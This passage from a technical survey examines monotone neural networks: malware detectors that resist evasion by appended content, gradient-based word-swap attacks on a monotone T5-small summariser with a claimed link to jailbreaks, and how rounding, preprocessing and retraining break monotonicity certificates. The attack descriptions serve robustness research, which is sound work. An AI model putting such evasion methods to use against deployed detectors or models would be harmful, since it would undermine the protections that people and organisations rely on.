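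The non-negative version of MalConv is less accurate than the ordinary one mainly because it misses more malware. It misses 112 of every 1,000 malicious files, compared with 28 for the ordinary version. Fleshman and colleagues think this is acceptable because, for security products, missed detections are preferable to false alarms. Whether it is a good trade depends on how many attackers adapt their files to the detector.

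The 0.6% evasion is unexpected because a monotone detector should allow none. MalConv fills short files to a fixed length with a padding symbol, which it had learned to treat as weak evidence of malware. Adding material to a file replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence. Fleshman and colleagues suggest forcing the symbol's representation to zero. *Mal2GCN* (2021) attributes the problem to the layer that turns each byte into a list of numbers. Even with non-negative weights in that layer, MalConv is not monotone. Non-negative weights in the later layers guarantee that adding to a file can't lower its score only if the addition never lowers the inputs to those layers. *Mal2GCN* instead represents a program as a graph, and its non-negative version has a guarantee against harmless-looking code added inside the program's functions.

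*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) formalizes this requirement by proving that a monotone detector is robust if no change available to the attacker can lower a feature. Histograms usually fail this condition because a larger share for one value means smaller shares for the rest. The paper also proves the converse, that every robust detector is monotone after a suitable change of features. This is a limited result because we could use the verdict itself as the only feature, and an attacker can't turn a robust detector's verdict from 1 to 0. The practical problem is to find informative features that an attacker can't lower, and the paper proposes learning them together with the monotone detector.

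### In use since 2018

Microsoft added its first monotone detectors to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus in late 2018, citing the work of Incer and colleagues. The detectors are logistic regressions that run alongside ordinary models. They catch less malware overall, but on an average of 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocks malware that no other model catches. This is the clearest evidence that the guarantee is useful in practice, although Microsoft reported the figure itself and gave no false-alarm rate.

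Microsoft's detectors ignore digital signatures because attackers have obtained trusted certificates by impersonating real companies. Incer and colleagues assumed attackers can't get a trusted signature, and they limited the feature to well-known signers to make the assumption more plausible. If an attacker gets one, the feature falls from 1 to 0 and the guarantee no longer applies.

Running both kinds of model recovers most of the lost detection. Incer and colleagues flagged a file if either their monotone or their ordinary detector did, with stricter thresholds to keep false alarms near 1%. Together they caught 73% of malware, almost as much as the ordinary detector alone. An attacker can't hide the 56% that the monotone detector caught by adding to the files, but may be able to hide the other 17% that way.

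In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) try to make a single model, MalSets, robust without losing detection accuracy. An unrestricted encoder turns each feature of a file, such as a permission or an imported function, into a list of numbers. The model then takes the largest value in each position across all the features and passes these maxima to a monotone network. If two features become (1, 0) and (0, 3), the maxima are (1, 3). Adding a third feature with the values (−5, 2) changes nothing, and no added feature could lower either maximum. The encoder can have any complexity because the guarantee depends only on the maximum and the monotone network. Herzog and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection on unmodified files with the robustness of earlier monotone detectors. Because the encoder takes features as text, it can also handle ones that did not exist during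 training.

These guarantees don't cover an attacker who rewrites a program or hides its contents, since that can remove features from the detector's input. They also don't help with malware that the detector never recognised. When Incer and colleagues tested detectors on files from about 15 months after the training data, the monotone one caught 44% of the malware and the ordinary one 47%, with several times as many false alarms as before.

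### Monotone does not mean robust

In image recognition, robustness usually means that small changes to the input, in any direction, don't change the answer. Monotonicity doesn't imply this. For example, the function 1000x is monotone, but changing x by 0.01 changes its value by 10. Corner evaluation even helps an attacker who can shift every feature of a monotone network by a small amount, because the most damaging shift is at a corner and finding it takes no search. The defender can compute the worst case just as easily, but monotonicity doesn't limit how bad it is.

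Liu and colleagues nevertheless found a benefit in their classifiers for pairs of handwritten digits. They attacked each classifier by repeatedly adjusting the pixels to increase its error, within a fixed limit per pixel. The monotone classifiers stayed more accurate than the ordinary ones at every attack strength they tried. However, the attacker changes the pixels, and the monotonicity constraint does not cover them. No theorem connects the constraint to the result, and they tried only one type of attack, so others might still succeed.

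Fleshman and colleagues used non-negative weights in the last layers of image classifiers, which lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on four datasets. The attacks they tested could no longer cause confident errors, but could more easily cause low-confidence ones. They say that stronger attacks defeat the defence, and they describe tasks with many classes as a weakness of their approach.

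### Monotone feed-forward layers in a language model

Cooper and colleagues make the most ambitious claim, that monotonicity makes language models more robust. They trained T5-small, with its feed-forward parts made monotone, to summarise texts, and attacked it by swapping up to five words or word pieces in each text. The attack uses the gradients of the model's error to choose the swaps expected to increase the error most, and it succeeds if the error grows by more than 10%. ROUGE-L measures how closely a summary matches one written by a person.

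| Model | Successful attacks | Average increase in error | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5-small | 69% | 21.3% | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 63% | 16.2% | 25.0 |
| Monotone feed-forward parts | 19% | 5.2% | 24.2 |

The attack figures come from 100 news articles and the ROUGE-L scores from 200. The drop from 63% to 19% is far too large to be explained by the choice of articles. The 0.8 difference in ROUGE-L is well within the uncertainty, though a second dataset showed a similar small loss.

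The paper's methods section defines a successful attack as a 10% drop in ROUGE-L, but its results use the model's error instead. The monotone model makes larger errors to begin with, so the same absolute increase is a smaller percentage. This can't explain the whole effect, because the absolute increase was also smaller, at 0.14 against 0.35 for the baseline. But since the results don't use ROUGE-L, nobody has shown that the summaries hold up better under attack.

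It is uncertain how much of the gain comes from monotonicity, because the new feed-forward parts differ from the old ones in more than the signs of their weights. They also work on a fixed set of combinations of the model's internal signals and start out close to zero, while the baseline appears to keep T5's original design. A model with the new design and unrestricted weights would separate the effect of monotonicity from that of the other changes. Repeating the attack with two other random seeds gave identical results, but it used the same trained models, so it doesn't measure how much the result varies between training runs.

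Cooper and colleagues offer an explanation based on gradients. Some activations level off at high inputs, where their slope is almost zero. With non-negative weights, raising the inputs to a feed-forward part can't move a unit from this flat region back to a steeper one. More units therefore stay flat, which weakens the gradients that guide the attack. The explanation doesn't apply to ReLU, which does not level off at high inputs.

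If the explanation is right, weak gradients make damaging changes harder to find by this method, but the changes may still exist. Kouzemtchenko found this problem with distillation, a rival defence for malware detectors that trains a network on the softened outputs of another. Direct attacks on the distilled network rarely succeeded, but 95.3% of files altered to fool an undefended network also fooled the distilled one.

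The same check would be easy to run on T5-small by taking the word swaps that work against the baseline and trying them on the monotone model. The only other attack in the paper does not use gradients in this way. It searches for one short piece of text that harms the model's output when placed in front of any article. It barely affected any of the three models, raising their errors by 0.73% to 0.97%, so it doesn't show whether the monotone model resists other kinds of attack.

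The paper also presents its results as relevant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. However, the experiments measure only summarisation, and T5-small is tiny by current standards. Because attention is unconstrained, the model as a whole is not monotone, and Cooper and colleagues state that they provide no formal certificate of robustness. A malware detector's guarantee depends on a clear definition of raising the input, which is adding material to the file. It is much harder to say which changes to a prompt raise the input, and an attacker is free to make changes that don't.

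## What does a monotonicity certificate leave uncovered in use?

A certificate covers only pairs of network inputs that differ in a single feature. In a deployed system, features change together, software transforms the data before it reaches the network, processors round the results, and developers retrain the network. A lender's score can therefore fall when an applicant's income rises, even if the proof is correct. A certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside the box it was proved for, measure the size of an effect, or show that the lender chose the right direction for the effect.

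### Income and debt move together

The score B(x) − 2d, where x is income and d is debt, never falls when income rises and debt stays fixed. An applicant with an income of 1 and no debt scores 2. She then finds a better job and borrows money for a car, which brings her income to 2 and her debt to 1. Her score falls to 3 − 2 = 1.

The higher income did help her, since with the new debt and her old income she would have scored 0. But a lender who expects scores to rise as customers earn more could be wrong about most of them. If debt grows by c for each extra unit of income, the score f changes at the rate

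∂f/∂x + c · ∂f/∂d.

With c = 1 and an income above 1, the combined slope is 1 − 2 = −1. A checker can minimise this slope over the box just as it minimises the slope in income alone, but c has to come from data and differs from person to person.

### Raw data and encoded inputs

Some features can't stay fixed because the software calculates them from the one that changes. Suppose a network takes income and the ratio of savings to income as inputs, and outputs income plus twice the ratio. It is monotone in both inputs. An applicant with savings of 2 and an income of 1 scores 1 + 4 = 5, but if her income doubles, her score falls to 2 + 2 = 4.

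Derived features don't always break monotonicity. For example, the Loan Defaulter data contain both income and the debt-to-income ratio. Raising income with debt fixed lowers the ratio, and both changes should reduce the predicted risk. In general, the score is monotone in a raw feature if raising that feature never moves an encoded input in the direction that lowers the output.

Income bands often fail this condition. For example, a network may have three indicators, for low, middle and high income, exactly one of which is 1 for each applicant. If their weights are 1, 3 and 2, the network is monotone in every indicator, because all the weights are positive. But when an applicant moves from the middle band to the high one, the middle indicator drops to 0 and the high one rises to 1, so the score falls from 3 to 2. The certificate covers only raising one indicator while the others stay fixed,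 which would put an applicant in two bands at once. The indicators "at least middle" and "at least high" avoid the problem, because a higher income can only turn zeros into ones.

A monotonicity certificate also doesn't cover the handling of missing values. If the software replaces a missing income with an average of 3, network B gives an applicant who earns 1 a score of 2 when she reports her income and 4 when she leaves the field blank.

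The most reliable remedy is to include the preprocessing in the function being checked, so that its input is the raw data. This is easy for fixed scaling, which is another linear layer. Ratios need a verifier that can handle division.

### Rounding and quantisation

Many systems quantise a network to save memory and time, storing its numbers with only a few digits. Suppose a system rounds the output of each hidden unit in B to the nearest whole number.

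| x | First unit | Second unit | Exact output | Quantised output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.8, rounded to 3 | 0.4, rounded to 0 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 1.6 | 3.2, rounded to 3 | 0.6, rounded to 1 | 2.6 | 2 |

The quantised network is not monotone, although B is. Rounding to hundredths would likewise produce decreases of 0.01. The version of B with non-negative weights, ReLU(x + R(x − 1) + 1), stays monotone under any such rounding because each step of the calculation is non-decreasing.

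Ordinary processors follow IEEE 754, a standard for arithmetic with a limited number of digits. *Monotonicity of Multi-Term Floating-Point Adders* (Mikaitis, 2023) proves that under this standard, adding terms in a fixed order keeps the weighted sums in a network with non-negative weights monotone.

The activation function needs its own check because rounding can make it decrease. SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases in exact arithmetic. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. This happens because x appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and rounding makes the denominator too large.

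The processors that run most large networks are a bigger problem, because their matrix units don't round after every addition. On an NVIDIA A100, Mikaitis added nine numbers, eight of which were 1. With 33,554,430 as the ninth, the result was 33,554,436. Raising the ninth number to 33,554,432 lowered the result to 33,554,432. The unit aligns all the numbers with the largest one and drops any digits that don't fit. The new ninth number is 2²⁵, where the smallest step the unit keeps grows from 1 to 2, so the eight ones disappear. A network could therefore pass the sign test and still have an output that falls when an input rises on this hardware.

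Khattak and Mikaitis found in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) that the low-precision matrix units of the newer H100 and B200 don't follow IEEE 754 either. For 8-bit inputs, one mode of the H100 keeps only 13 binary digits after the point when it aligns the terms to add them. Under their model of this mode, raising one term from 2 − 2⁻¹³ to 2 while 32 others equal 2⁻¹³ lowers the sum from about 2.004 to 2. The B200 can keep 25 digits for such inputs, which makes these falls much smaller.

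In ordinary networks, rounding errors are usually tiny. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a guarantee other than monotonicity: that no small change to an image alters its predicted class. In three classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding invalidated certificates only for changes of roughly 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any size of practical interest.

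But someone who controls the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray added a million to the bias of every unit in a classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect at the output. This barely changes the function in exact arithmetic, but it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 test images with a certificate now had a nearby image that the classifier put in a different class. An auditor who receives a network from its developer therefore can't assume that rounding is harmless.

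A bound on the rounding error gives a weaker guarantee for the real system. If the computed score is always within e of the exact one, raising a monotone feature can lower the computed score by at most 2e, because rounding may add e to the score before the change and subtract e from the score after it. Murray computes such bounds for ReLU networks, but not for the matrix units described above.

Checking the program itself would close the gap, but current tools can't do this reliably for whole networks. Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%. The organisers of the annual verification competition have also had to allow for rounding. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues accepted a counterexample as proof of a violation only if it met the specification exactly in a fixed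 software environment. If its outputs met the specification only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still scored points, but the result couldn't overrule another tool's proof.

### Changes to the weights

A certificate that depends on the biases applies to one exact set of parameters. Networks A and B have the same weights, so an update that changes only the biases can make a monotone network non-monotone. The network must therefore be checked again after every retraining, unless its architecture guarantees monotonicity.

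*Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) describes a method meant to preserve proofs during retraining. For each property, the method keeps a list of conditions on the units in every layer and uses it to guide retraining. A third party can then check the conditions layer by layer instead of verifying the whole network again.

Weights can also change by accident, for example when radiation flips a bit in memory. Wurm shows that deciding whether a ReLU network stays safe under every fault within given limits is ∀ℝ-complete, so it is at least as hard as checking monotonicity. The problem is this hard because unknown weights multiply unknown signals, which makes the conditions nonlinear.

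For a network with non-negative weights, flipping one weight's sign bit is enough to break the guarantee. A system that stores a parameter v and computes the weight as exp(v) at run time is safer, because a flipped bit in v may ruin the predictions but can't make the weight negative.

### A wildfire detector

The most detailed industrial case is an airborne wildfire detector from the defence company Elbit Systems. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) checked whether a stronger fire signal could lower the detector's confidence. The detector's first network picks out suspicious regions in infrared images, and its second decides whether each one contains a fire. The researchers verified only the second network, which has 92,481 parameters. Its input is a pair of 25-by-25-pixel images, an earlier one without a fire and the current one.

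Raising a single pixel would mean little here, since a brighter fire changes several pixels at once. The researchers therefore took real background images b and added a simulated fire pattern t to the current image, multiplied by an intensity s. They put this step in front of the network as a linear layer,

L(s) = b + s·t,

so that the combined network has just one input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then had to prove that the confidence at every s from 1 to 2 is at least as high as at s = 1.

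| Result | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,134 | 56.4% |
| Counterexample found | 877 | 43.6% |
| Total | 2,011 | 100% |

Each query took less than five minutes, but each proof covers only one background and one fire pattern, a single line through a space of 1,250 pixel values. A different hillside, or the same fire shifted one pixel to the left, needs a new proof, so the 1,134 proofs can't be combined into a guarantee for the next flight.

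The queries also test a weaker property than monotonicity, because they compare each intensity only with the baseline, not with other intensities. For example, between x = 0 and x = 4 the function −A rises from 0 to 2 and falls back to 0, so it is not monotone. It would still pass a test of this kind, because it never drops below its starting value. A query with two intensities and two copies of the network would test monotonicity along the line.

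The 877 counterexamples aren't necessarily missed fires, because the system raises an alarm whenever the confidence exceeds a threshold. Refaeli and colleagues don't report how far the confidence fell or how often it crossed that threshold. They use the failures to find troublesome backgrounds and retrain the network.

They also tried to prove that the detector still recognises a fire when the sensor blurs it. This property has two inputs for the fire's position, one for blur and one for intensity. The verifier proved 548 cases, refuted 212 and ran out of time on 1,251. The manufacturer's formula for the blur was too complicated for the verifier, so they replaced it with a small neural network. The network's measured errors were below the sensor's noise, but the proofs apply to this approximation, not to the formula.

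### Aircraft maintenance

According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), airlines can use estimates of remaining life, like those in the Collins Aerospace benchmark, to plan aircraft maintenance, and future systems could show the estimates to pilots during flight. As in the wildfire project, each monotonicity proof starts from one given input, so it doesn't cover the next engine's readings.

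*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) uses a tree-shaped model instead of a neural network. Its estimates of remaining life are monotone if the model builds its output levels as cumulative sums. The work involved no solver and includes no certification claim. The paper also describes the limits on official use of such models. The operator's aviation authority checks that a ground-based algorithm is effective and reliable, and allows it to count only towards maintenance tasks that don't affect safety. A proof of monotonicity would not show that the estimates are accurate enough for that purpose.

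### What credit rules require

Wurm writes that regulation requires monotonicity in credit scoring, insurance pricing and parts of clinical decision support, but cites no law. The European rules that Polo-Molina and colleagues cite are less specific. Article 179(1)(a) of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires only that estimates be plausible and intuitive, and the European Banking Authority adds that someone should assess the economic relationship between each risk driver and the model's output.

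Polo-Molina and colleagues describe these texts as requiring a sensible relationship, and they infer monotonicity from that themselves. They argue that a model in which a better credit history reduces the chance of a loan would be neither plausible nor intuitive. That is convincing for credit history, but a relationship that rises and then falls could be plausible for age. The requirement concerns the models that banks use to rate borrowers, so it does not automatically extend to every lender's scorecard.

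In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants to the specific reasons for a refusal, which a lender can state whether or not its model is monotone. The Act's rule on age is closer to a monotonicity requirement. A statistical scoring system may use age, but it may not count an elderly applicant's age against them. Under the implementing regulation, this includes treating elderly applicants less favourably than the age group the lender favours most. A score that never falls with age would pass that comparison, but so would one that dips in middle age and recovers by 62, the age at which the regulation starts to define applicants as elderly.

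Monotonicity makes these rules easier to follow, but they don't require it. Suppose a lender uses network A and tells an applicant with an income of 1 that her income is too low. If she raises it to 2 and applies again, her score falls from −1 to −2. With B, raising her income could never lower her score as long as her other features stayed the same.
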